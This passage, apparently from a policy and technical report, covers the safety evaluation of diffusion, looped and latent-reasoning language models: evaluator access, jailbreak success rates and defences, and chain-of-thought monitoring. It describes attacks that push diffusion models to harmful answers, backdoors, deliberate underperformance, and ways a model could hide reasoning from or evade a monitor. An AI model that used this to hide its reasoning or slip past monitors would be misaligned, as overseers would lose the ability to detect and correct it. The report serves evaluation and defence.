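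| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels are meant to make the EU Code of Practice more concrete. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each. They consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was publicly known to have piloted AL3, which involves full internal access, on a closed model.

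Practice has sometimes fallen short of AL1. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can try known attacks and public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. That might be tolerable for a familiar design, since existing tests should mostly work, but evaluators of a new design may first have to find out whether their tools work at all, as Halloran did with Nanbeige.

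More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities let evaluators get precise results from fewer samples, which saves time. A company that doesn't want to disclose much about a model could allow deeper access to the model itself instead. But Charnock and colleagues warn that this has limits, since even an evaluator with the whole training set would struggle to find a hidden backdoor (a harmful behaviour that a secret signal sets off) by sending prompts.

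### What a new design requires

The suggested uses depend mainly on how capable or risky the model is. A diffusion model that matched its predecessor's benchmark scores could therefore look like a minor update and get only AL1. The information evaluators would receive also omits the model's own architecture, though it includes the architecture of the safety filters and of the software around an agent.

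A more sensible minimum for a new design is AL2 plus a private description of the architecture and generation scheme. The ability to change the sampling method matters most for a diffusion model. An evaluator with AL1 access might see only the finished text at the company's chosen number of steps, while one with AL2 access could test the same dangerous request at 12 steps and at 48. The developer should also provide the unfinished drafts, which none of the levels covers because autoregressive models don't produce them.

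Token probabilities need some adaptation too. With iLLaDA, Nie and colleagues improved on the usual likelihood estimate for choosing between possible answers by revealing the tokens of each answer one at a time, starting with the one the model was most confident about. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose from 74.3 to 76.6 percent. An evaluator who received only one probability for each finished answer couldn't use this method.

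For a looped transformer, evaluators need to control the number of loops. Latent reasoning requires the most access. At AL1, evaluators rely on the raw chain of thought to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or deliberately underperforming, but a model that reasons in vectors may not produce a chain of thought. Evaluators would then need its internal states, which AL2 doesn't guarantee, so they should have AL3 access to a latent-reasoning model even if its benchmark scores are ordinary.

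### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies, which could solve much of the problem of limited time and information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

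OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These arrangements are much stronger than the assurance METR has had before. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI gave METR only a statement that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was useful, but METR couldn't tell from it which tests the company had run or whether they suited the model. An embedded evaluator may be able to ask about a design while engineers are still working on it, instead of discovering it a week before release.

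An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access to the model, and architecture is an obvious thing for a company to redact. A redacted report can still be informative if it gives the evaluator's conclusion and describes the kind of evidence removed. For example, METR could report that a model's opaque serial depth was three times its predecessor's without revealing the number of layers. Readers should be more cautious about a report that doesn't mention the design at all, because the evaluators may have examined it and found nothing worrying, or it may have been outside their agreed scope.

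METR now works inside two competing companies. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This risk gives both companies a reason to limit what METR sees. It is also a practical reason to assign different staff to each company, although METR's judgement is valuable partly because of its experience across companies.

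### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models for dangerous capabilities and test the safeguards meant to contain them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given them unusually detailed access to safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, this included several versions of Anthropic-style "constitutional classifiers", which screen prompts and answers, along with the classifiers' scores, content policies, known weaknesses and details of how the safeguards work. This information lets testers look for weak points directly instead of guessing where they are.

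The terms of outside testing vary from one release to the next, and the developer often largely sets them. Developers have often volunteered for assessments that no law required. The US government's cyber tests under the June 2026 executive order are classified, so outsiders may never learn how a model performed.

An assessor should check exactly what an institute tested. For example, the UK institute examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but its check of their final version was incomplete. A reader who learns only that the institute tested GPT-5.5 could wrongly assume that the released safeguards passed. Early testing is useful because developers often fix the problems that testers report, but those fixes then need to be tested too.

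Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release, so evaluators may test a version quite different from the one customers get. With a new design, a late change to the number of loops or refinement steps could matter even if the weights stay the same. An assessor should ask each outside tester when it had access, which version and settings it used, and whether it repeated any tests on the final product.

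### The case for keeping architecture secret

Companies have good commercial reasons to hide a new architecture, because competitors can learn a lot from even a few paragraphs about it. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that two passes through the layers gave the best trade-off. Further passes improved the model only slightly, slowed training a lot and made it less stable. Training a looped model from scratch also worked significantly better than converting an ordinary transformer. Competitors can now skip most of the many experiments that led to these findings.

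The team also tried sharing cache entries between the two passes, which halved the cache's memory use, but rejected this because the performance gains were smaller. The released model therefore keeps the passes separate, so its opaque serial depth is only about double that of the same network run once. With a shared cache, the depth could have been far higher, and a safety evaluator can't tell the two designs apart by reading the model's answers.

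Evaluators who don't know the architecture can't count training compute properly or tell whether they have tested the most capable setting. They may also misread their results. If a model suddenly does better on a hard task without writing out more reasoning, it might have learned more in training, or it might be doing more hidden computation for each token. Which explanation is right affects whether monitoring the chain of thought will still work.

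Security is a more serious concern than competition. White-box access might help a malicious evaluator reconstruct parts of a model or steal its weights, and details of the safeguards could help attackers get around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, read documents on site, and use temporary accounts that record what they do. These measures take staff time, and a small developer may have few people who know how to set them up.

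Some architectural details are also hard to keep secret. An evaluator who receives token probabilities may be able to work out a model's hidden size, one of the three numbers in the standard depth formula, so a company that grants AL2 access gains little by withholding it. Developers who have signed the EU Code must already describe the architecture of their systemic-risk models to the AI Office, so they are often deciding how many people to tell, not whether to tell anyone.

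These arguments justify keeping the details out of public documents, but not keeping them from evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators need only the few facts about loops, refinement steps and caches that determine how much hidden computation the model can do, not the whole training recipe. The developer could tell these facts to two or three named people at each evaluator and let them publish only their conclusions. If it refuses, the evaluators should state in their report that they did not know the architecture, because they can't rule out a more capable setting they never saw.

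## Checking that existing safety tests are valid for the new design

An evaluator with good access to a model can still reach a wrong conclusion by using a test built for another kind of model. A safety test is valid for a new design if its result still supports the conclusion people draw from it, such as that the model refuses dangerous requests. Evaluators mostly use five tools: scores based on token probabilities, judgements of sampled answers, fixed sets of adversarial prompts, filters that check text as it streams, and probes of internal activations. Each depends on assumptions about how a model generates text, and diffusion models break several of them. Researchers have measured some of the consequences.

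### Scores based on token probabilities

In many benchmarks, the evaluator takes a question with several ready-made answers, calculates the probability the model assigns to each, and counts the most probable as the model's choice, instead of having the model write its own answer. Evaluators also use probabilities to calculate perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. Both methods assume that the model can give the exact probability of a text. An autoregressive model can, because it always writes in the same order.

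A masked diffusion model learns to fill in blanks in any order, so the probability of a text is an average over all possible orders. Ten tokens can be filled in 3,628,800 (10!) different orders, and the network has to run again for each one. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number is even higher because the model can also fill several positions in one step.

Evaluators therefore use a lower bound, called the ELBO (evidence lower bound). If σ is an order and p(x | σ) is the probability of text x when the model fills it in that order, then:

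log p(x) = log(average over σ of p(x | σ)) ≥ average over σ of log p(x | σ)

The right-hand side is convenient because a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate of it. In practice, evaluators pick a random rate t between 0 and 1, blank out each token with probability t, and ask the model to predict the blanks. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* gives the bound in this form:

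bound = average over t and blanks of (1/t) × (sum of log-probabilities of the blanked tokens)

Dividing by t corrects for the share of tokens blanked.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability, and real networks aren't that consistent. Suppose a test compares a harmful answer with a refusal, and each is two tokens long, so there are two orders:

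| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Exact probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The exact probability is the average of the probabilities under the two orders, while the bound is the square root of their product. This model assigns a higher probability to the harmful answer than to the refusal, but an evaluator using the bound would record a refusal.

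The error can be large in real models too. *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin et al., 2026) tested a diffusion-style model that writes in blocks of four tokens. Four tokens can be written in only 24 orders, so it was feasible to calculate the exact perplexity, 18.46. The usual bound gave 21.36, and a comparable autoregressive model scored 17.54. The diffusion-style model was worse by 0.92, but the bound made the difference look like 3.82, about four times as large.

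Ivanov and colleagues also propose an upper bound, which uses a positive guess ψ at the probability:

log p(x) ≤ log ψ + (p(x) − ψ) / ψ

With a guess of 0.22 for the harmful answer in the table, this gives an upper limit of about 0.252, so the probability would lie between 0.20 and 0.252. That range includes the refusal's 0.22, so the evaluator would know that the test was inconclusive about which answer the model prefers. The method works well for short blocks but is unreliable for long texts that a model doesn't divide into blocks.

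The ELBO is also flawed because it assumes the model fills positions in random order. LLaDA, Dream and several other open models instead use a fixed rule, such as filling the position they are most confident about. Under a fixed rule, only one order can produce a given text. Turok and colleagues replay that order, put in the text's real tokens instead of the model's choices, and add up the log-probabilities to get the exact log-probability of the text.

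Rescoring LLaDA-8B on six multiple-choice tasks, without changing its weights, raised its accuracy on all six. Average accuracy was 54.3 percent when scored with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), 56.8 percent when the model filled its most confident positions first, and 58.5 percent when it filled positions from left to right. On a reading test from the US law school admission exam, accuracy rose from 55.4 to 65.1 percent. An error that size in a test of dangerous knowledge could make a model appear to be below a threshold it had passed.

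Exact replay doesn't work for samplers that choose positions at random or revise tokens they have already placed, so it can't be used on DiffusionGemma. Turok and colleagues also left out tasks with short answers, because short answers leave little room for error in the ELBO. A test that asks only for a letter such as A or B should therefore be fairly safe from this problem.

According to *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), different families of diffusion models have different bounds, so their perplexities aren't comparable. Some researchers avoid the bounds by using a separate model to measure how probable the diffusion model's output is. But *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that this score also depends on how varied the output is. In one of Turok and colleagues' experiments, the most repetitive text got the best score, while a language model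 acting as judge ranked the same text worst.

### Judgements of sampled answers

An evaluator can avoid using probabilities by having a person or another model judge the answers the model writes. This works for any architecture, but it assumes that the sampled answers resemble the ones users will get. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the sampler, the procedure that decides what to fill in and when, as one of four components of a diffusion model. A safety result therefore applies to the combination of weights and sampler that was tested, not to the weights alone.

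*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on these settings. It tested four open models, LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream, on harmful requests from two public collections. Each model filled in its answers in six different orders, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. When the models received only the user's request and gave 256-token answers, none gave harmful answers more than 3 percent of the time.

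That result depended on the length of the answer. The rate of harmful answers was about 1 percent at 128 or 256 tokens but about 14 percent at 1,024. A developer could therefore get a reassuring score by testing short answers and then sell a product that gives longer ones.

Long answers can also make a model look safer than it is. When Mo and colleagues added misleading context to the requests, the rate of harmful answers fell sharply at 1,024 tokens, largely because the models had started to repeat themselves or write nonsense. Filling positions in random order looked safer in some tests for a similar reason. A model that produces gibberish hasn't refused, so judges should score whether an answer makes sense separately from whether it is harmful.

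An evaluation report on a diffusion model should state at least these settings:

| Setting | Typical values | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 128 to 1,024 tokens in TrustLDM | Harmful answers rose from about 1 to about 14 percent |
| Number of steps | 256 steps for 256 tokens in TrustLDM; usually 12 to 16 for DiffusionGemma | Perplexity of one model rose from 18.46 to 97.78 when it filled four tokens at once instead of one at a time |
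| Block length | 16 for Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA, 256 for DiffusionGemma | Little effect on harmful answers between 16 and 128 |
| Order of unmasking | Most confident first, left to right, random | Privacy leaks ranged from 23 to 54 percent on plain requests |
| Revision of earlier tokens | None, re-blanking or overwriting | Determines whether the model can undo an early mistake |

The privacy figures come from 500 cases in which the model played a database manager and users asked it for private details. The model leaked least when it filled in text from right to left, but Mo and colleagues attribute this to poor output rather than better judgement.

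The biggest gap in this evidence is that TrustLDM's main tests used as many steps as tokens, so the models filled in roughly one token per step. People mostly want diffusion models for their speed, which comes from filling in many tokens at once. DiffusionGemma, for example, typically settles about 16 to 21 tokens per step. The TrustLDM results don't show how safe a model is at that rate. If a service chooses the number of steps separately for each request, the developer should also report the rule for choosing it.

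### Fixed sets of adversarial prompts

Evaluators often reuse prompts that got around the safety training of earlier models. This assumes that attacks that work against one kind of model will also work against another. But diffusion models have resisted many, though not all, attacks built for autoregressive models, and have often failed against attacks suited to their design.

Mo and colleagues measured how much the harmful rate changed when they supplied extra context with each request. These are the results for 50 requests from AdvBench, one of the two public collections, averaged over the six orders:

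| Model | Request only | Safety warning added | Most damaging fixed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 3% | 36% | 90% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 2% | 25% | 93% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Dream | 0% | 5% | 81% |

Even a warning about the harm made the models less safe. An automated search for the worst context and settings then led every model to give harmful answers to 98 to 100 percent of requests.

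Inception's commercial model, Mercury Edit 2, showed the same pattern. It gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but the harmful rate rose to 70 percent on AdvBench with fixed context and to 94 percent with the automated search. With only 50 requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, but that is still far below 94 percent. An assessor who sees a near-perfect refusal score for a diffusion model should ask whether any of the attacks were designed for diffusion.

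*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the order in which diffusion language models unmask tokens helps explain why they comply with harmful requests. When a prompt disguises a harmful request, words of refusal and words of compliance can both be likely at different positions. Most of these models keep the highest-confidence tokens, which may discard the refusal. Choosing positions at random lowered LLaDA's rate of harmful responses on one set of disguised requests from 24.0 to 20.7 percent, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 74.7 to 63.9 percent.

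DiffuGuard tries to get the benefit without that cost. It ranks positions by this score:

score = (1 − α) × confidence + α × random number

The weight α starts high and falls steadily to zero by the last step. Li and colleagues concentrate the randomness at the start because they found that early tokens largely determine whether the whole answer is safe. DiffuGuard also checks how far a prompt has shifted the model's internal state from its state for the underlying request. If the shift is too large, it blanks out part of the first block and has the model rewrite it. This check requires someone to separate the underlying request from the rest of the prompt, which could be hard in real use.

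Across four models and six sets of attacks, DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9 to 27.8 percent. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered it further to 14.7 percent, the paper's headline figure. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026), a later test by another group, found a smaller reduction on LLaDA, from 63.3 to 46.1 percent across nine sets of harmful requests and attacks. These averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks, so an assessor shouldn't compare defences using averages from different papers.

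### Filters that read text as it streams

A streaming filter relies on text arriving in order and not changing once approved. Masked diffusion without revision violates only the first condition, but DiffusionGemma violates both because it can overwrite its tokens.

A simple fix is to hold back each block until the model has finished it and then run the filter. This suits most modern diffusion models, which still produce their blocks in order. However, it delays the output, and a filter that reads 256 tokens at a time can't stop the model after the first dangerous sentence. Developers who want to stop a model earlier need a filter that can read drafts full of blanks or random tokens. They should test the filter's error rates on such drafts, because its error rates on ordinary text are a poor guide to how it will perform on them.

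The model could also learn to stop a harmful answer itself. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) first presented evidence that the safety training of LLaDA models is shallow. They gave versions with and without safety training 150 harmful prompts with partly written harmful answers, and compared what the two versions predicted next. The predictions differed a lot in the first few steps but soon became similar, whether the models filled positions from left to right, at random or by confidence, so the safety training had little effect once a harmful answer was under way.

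Their method, A2D, blanks out random words in harmful answers and trains the model to put an end-of-text marker in each blank. In harmless answers, the model learns to restore the original words. Because the blanks can be anywhere, the model learns to stop at any position and any stage of writing. Jeung and colleagues trained on 30,000 examples and measured the average success rate over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack:

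| Model | Before A2D | After A2D |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 2.8% |

Ordinary refusal training brought LLaDA down only to 51.5 percent. A2D barely changed LLaDA's general ability score, which fell from 66.6 to 66.2, and slightly raised its coding score. The system can also refuse immediately if the probability of the end marker is high enough in the first step, which is up to 19.3 times faster than writing out a refusal.

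A2D is the most promising of these defences because it trains the model for the way it generates text. But the claim that it causes no unnecessary refusals needs more checking. Jeung and colleagues report none on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while Hazimeh and colleagues found that LLaDA refused 12 percent of XSTest questions before they added any defence. The two groups probably counted refusals differently. A2D also changes the model's weights, so evaluators have to test the retrained model.

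### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in a model's hidden states, such as a sign that a request is harmful. It relies on the pattern appearing at a known place in the network and looking the same as it did in training. On an autoregressive model, a developer can run a probe on the prompt before the model writes anything.

Masked diffusion models offer somewhere else to look. The network calculates hidden states for every blank position in the answer, even before it has chosen a single token. In November 2026, Hazimeh and colleagues tested whether those states could reveal attacks that the prompt alone did not. They trained one linear probe on the prompt's hidden states and another on those of the blank answer, using 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests. Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two scores:

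s = λ × (prompt score) + (1 − λ) × (answer score)

The system refuses a request if s, the weighted average of the prompt and answer scores, reaches a threshold. For example, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a prompt score of 0.2 and an answer score of 0.9 give s = 0.55, so the system would refuse. The prompt probe alone would have allowed the request.

The average attack success rate on LLaDA fell from 63.3 percent with no defence to 11.3 percent with the prompt probe alone, and to 3.3 percent with both probes. The answer probe helped most against an attack designed for diffusion models. That attack succeeded 63 percent of the time against the prompt probe and 6 percent against the answer probe. A probe copied from an autoregressive model would have missed most of these attacks, even if it did well on older ones.

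LLaDA with ReFuse refused fewer than 1 percent of harmless requests on ordinary tasks, but its refusals on XSTest rose from 12.2 to 15.6 percent. Dream was harder to protect. The average attack success rate fell from 44.3 to 13.2 percent, but one attack built for autoregressive models still worked 87 percent of the time.

Probes and similar detectors also need new thresholds for each model. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) describes a defence that monitors the probability of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", in the first eight steps and the first eight positions of an answer. Its threshold comes from the model's behaviour on harmless requests, and is 0.00589 for LLaDA but 0.00221 for Dream. The eight-step window could also be a problem, because eight steps are a small part of a 256-step answer but more than half of a 12-step one. A developer who speeds up the sampler would need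 to recalibrate this defence even if the weights stayed the same.

### What the technical standards cover

Evaluators can follow the published guidance carefully and still miss most of these problems. The main US document, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. That scope is broad enough to include diffusion and looped models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 31, 2026, and acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

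In February 2026, NIST followed this with AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. It applies a type of statistical model to the scores of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. This helps an evaluator tell a real difference from chance. But the estimates cover only the conditions the evaluator sampled. If 1 percent of a model's answers are harmful at one answer length, a narrow margin of error around that figure wouldn't reveal that the rate is 14 percent at another length.

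NIST's newer draft, AI 200-2, leaves more of the test design to the evaluator. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building customised tests of anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. That flexibility suits new architectures, but it only helps an organisation that already knows which features of its model need testing.

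Government AI institutes also cooperate through an international network for measurement and evaluation, NAAIMES. Its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out safeguard tests, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), AI agents, and how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. These limits are reasonable for one document, but diffusion models did well on plain requests and badly under attack, so the guidance covers the part of testing where they looked safest.

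AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a ready-made safety test. Evaluators send prompts about potential harms to either a bare model or a complete system with its filters, then record the answers, according to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons uses a group of specially tuned models to grade the answers. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the AILuminate family covers 12 categories of hazard with nearly 60,000 text prompts and has been used to benchmark 109 models.

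This procedure uses only the model's text input and output, so it works for every architecture in this comparison. The grade applies only to the settings used in the test, so a buyer who runs the model with longer answers or fewer steps can't rely on it.

A draft AILuminate benchmark for attacks starts with 1,200 prompts from MLCommons to find how often a system answers safely under normal conditions. Testers then apply publicly known attacks, and MLCommons reports the drop as the "resilience gap":

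resilience gap = safe-answer rate without attacks − safe-answer rate under attack

With LLaDA's figures from TrustLDM, this formula gives a gap of 97 − 10 = 87 percentage points. Attacks built for autoregressive models could give a much smaller gap for the same model, so an assessor should find out which attacks the testers used before relying on the gap.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, so certification doesn't show that a company's refusal test works on a diffusion model. In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not its rules on general-purpose models.

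### Which tests carry over

The measurements above come from diffusion models, mostly research models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Large commercial models may have much stronger safety training, although Mercury Edit 2's results are a reason not to assume this. The measurements also can't replace tests of looped, state-space or hybrid models. The design of those models suggests where a test might go wrong, but finding out whether it does requires testing the models themselves.

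A looped transformer that writes from left to right still gives exact probabilities and streams its text in order. But both its probabilities and its answers can change with the number of loops, so a result needs to specify that number. Probes need more care, because the same layer produces different hidden states on each pass. A probe trained on the first pass may not work on the second. If a model usually runs two loops but sometimes runs 32, a probe trained on the usual runs would have no training data from the later loops.

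State-space and hybrid models that predict the next token also generate text in order and give exact probabilities. Most collections of harmful requests contain short prompts, which would hardly test these models' compressed memory. An evaluator could put a safety instruction before documents of increasing length and check whether the model still follows it.

| Instrument | Diffusion | Looped, left to right | State-space or hybrid, left to right |
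|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a whole answer | Needs exact replay where possible, otherwise bounds on both sides | Carries over at a stated number of loops | Carries over |
| Choice of a one-token label | Carries over if the label is the only blank | Carries over at a stated number of loops | Carries over |
| Judged answers | Scoring carries over; sampler settings need testing | Scoring carries over; test the fewest and most loops | Scoring carries over; add long inputs |
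| Adversarial prompts | Add attacks suited to diffusion | Repeat at different numbers of loops | Add long inputs |
| Streaming filter | Read finished blocks, or retrain for drafts | Carries over | Carries over |
| Activation probe | Retrain, and include blank answer positions | Retrain and check every pass | Retrain |

Evaluators can check an adapted test by running it on a version of the model without refusal training, which Charnock and colleagues include in even their lowest level of access. If the test rates that version as safe, the test is broken. For a converted model such as DiffusionGemma, they can also give the same requests to the autoregressive original. A large difference in either direction would be a reason to read the answers, because a higher refusal score might only mean the new model is giving incoherent answers.

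## Testing whether the model's reasoning can still be read

Developers used to argue that a model was safe mainly because it couldn't cause a catastrophe. That argument weakens as models improve, so developers increasingly also argue that a monitor reading the model's chain of thought would notice a dangerous plan. A new architecture can undermine this second argument even if every benchmark score and refusal rate stays the same, so the argument needs a separate test.

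*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes how monitoring a model's written reasoning could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer shows that the model can't do something dangerous, such as copying itself off the company's servers, without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch that reasoning. The chain of thought doesn't have to be complete or accurate. It can omit harmless thoughts and include irrelevant ones, as long as the model can't plan the dangerous act anywhere else.

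Looping and latent reasoning may let a model reason outside its visible chain of thought. To check, evaluators can repeat the dangerous-capability tests without a chain of thought, but Schulz warns that the results can mislead in both directions. The model may look more capable without a chain of thought than it is if it works through the problem in its visible answer. It may look less capable if it underperforms on purpose or has too few token positions to compute in. Adding meaningless filler tokens can help with the shortage, because the model can do useful computation at those positions regardless of their content. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models can already use filler this way without being trained to. In an ordinary transformer, filler allows more parallel computation but not a longer chain of dependent steps. Extra loops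 do lengthen that chain, so evaluators should test a looped model at its highest loop setting.

The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, separates two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning: the task may be too hard otherwise, or the model may just tend to do it. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in both cases, but finding none is strong evidence of safety only if the model needed to write, because a model that writes only out of habit could stop. The paper lists new architectures among the threats to monitoring but leaves the choice of architecture to developers. It recommends that they consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model, and calls for research on hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible.

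In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly treats chain-of-thought monitoring as one fragile layer among several and wants developers to publish monitorability results in their model cards.

### Five conditions to check in order

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a November 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman give assessors a list of five conditions for monitoring to work and say what developers should disclose about each.

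| Condition | What to ask the developer for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, plus the relevant details of the architecture | Reasoning moves into internal states |
| People can read it | Average legibility from 0 to 4, scored by an AI grader calibrated against human ratings | The text drifts into compressed or unnatural language |
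| It reflects the model's actual computation | Scores on several faithfulness tests, before and after post-training | The model invents a justification or hides a code in its wording |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviours that escape the monitor | The model evades the monitor or talks it round |
| Reading it adds something | Detection rates from actions alone, from reasoning alone and from both | The monitor does just as well without it |

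When a monitor misses harmful behaviour, an assessor should look for the earliest condition that fails. If the cause is unreadable text, a better monitor may not help much.

The third condition needs several tests because a chain of thought can mislead in different ways. Evaluators can add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, which catches justifications made up after the fact. They can delete or alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that part. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and a drop in performance then suggests that the exact wording carried hidden information.

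Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored out of 25 for qualities such as informativeness and ease of reporting. Access to raw reasoning scored 22. Architectural details scored only 17, largely because companies consider them sensitive, but the report includes them because a looped model could write a readable chain of thought while depending on it less. They left out a direct measure of how much reasoning happens internally, which scored 16. That omission matters for a new design because architectural details show how much reasoning a model could do internally, but not how much it does. Results from tests without a chain of thought would help evaluators estimate this.

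Their audit of disclosures up to mid-October 2026 rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each as partial on the first four indicators and full on the last. A partial rating typically means a company covered only one area or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind, for instance, measures legibility in roughly the recommended way but doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report such tests but measure faithfulness in different ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

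Davies and Bearman argue that full reporting is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator. Their ratings support a weaker claim, since no company was rated above "partial" on four of the five indicators. They recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent verification body repeat the audit with deeper access.

### Putting a number on monitorability

Many monitorability tests plant a hint in a question and check whether a monitor can tell that the model used it. The difficulty is that a model may get the right answer without the hint, and a monitor shouldn't lose marks for those cases. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that corrects for this:

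share due to the hint = (success rate with hint − success rate without) / success rate with hint

score = share of successes the monitor flags / share due to the hint, capped at 1

Suppose a model answers correctly 80 percent of the time with the hint and 50 percent without it. Then at least (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 37.5 percent of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor finds that the reasoning relied on the hint in 30 percent of those correct answers, the score is 0.3 / 0.375 = 0.8.

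Because of the cap, the score doesn't penalise a monitor for flagging too much, so it should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Hints are also a mild stand-in for the behaviour that worries people, since a model that fails to mention a leaked answer isn't necessarily able to hide a plan that takes many steps.

### The DiffusionGemma audit

Engels and colleagues' June 2026 audit of DiffusionGemma is the most thorough published check of this kind on a new design. They distinguish variable transparency (whether people can understand a snapshot of the model's state between steps) from algorithmic transparency (whether people can use those snapshots to work out how the model reached its answer).

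Almost all of the difference in opaque serial depth (the longest run of computation between readable states) between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 depends on whether people can read the vectors that DiffusionGemma passes between steps. With a context of 256,000 tokens, the automatic calculator gave Gemma 4 a depth of at most 21,235. If the vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's figure at 48 steps is 608,016, or 28.6 times as high. At its usual 12 to 16 steps, the ratio would be roughly 7 to 10. If the vectors count as readable, no unreadable stretch is longer than one step, and the figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The team tested directly whether people can read the vectors.

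The vectors blend possible tokens according to their probabilities. Suppose the model gives 55 percent to "3" and 40 percent to "7" at one position, and splits the other 5 percent among thousands of tokens. A reader can understand "probably 3, possibly 7", but the pattern in the last 5 percent could in principle carry information that nobody notices. The team erased that pattern by spreading the leftover probability evenly over the remaining tokens, at every position and every step.

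Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3 percent, or only the eight most likely tokens, was enough to match the original model's performance on a set of coding, mathematics and science benchmarks.

The team also checked whether the surviving tokens made sense, using 800 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. With the 3 percent cutoff, over 85 percent of the tokens matched or resembled a token in the final text at the same position or within ten places of it, even in the earliest steps. The vectors seem to contain mostly guesses about what to write. The eight-token version was harder to interpret because late in the process the model is nearly certain of one token, so the other seven are mostly noise. Engels and colleagues can't rule out that the noise carries some reasoning.

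This is good evidence for variable transparency, but it is based on average performance, so the cutoff might still hurt performance on particular kinds of problem. The audit also doesn't explain the tokens that matched nothing. Engels and colleagues warn that calling a vector "interpretable" could lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless.

Researchers who followed up the audit kept only the most likely token at each position. At first this hurt performance, mostly because the model got stuck repeating one token. Sampling with 96 steps instead of 48 and a stricter rule for accepting tokens largely fixed the problem. The model can therefore keep most of its performance without any record of the less likely tokens, though not at its standard settings.

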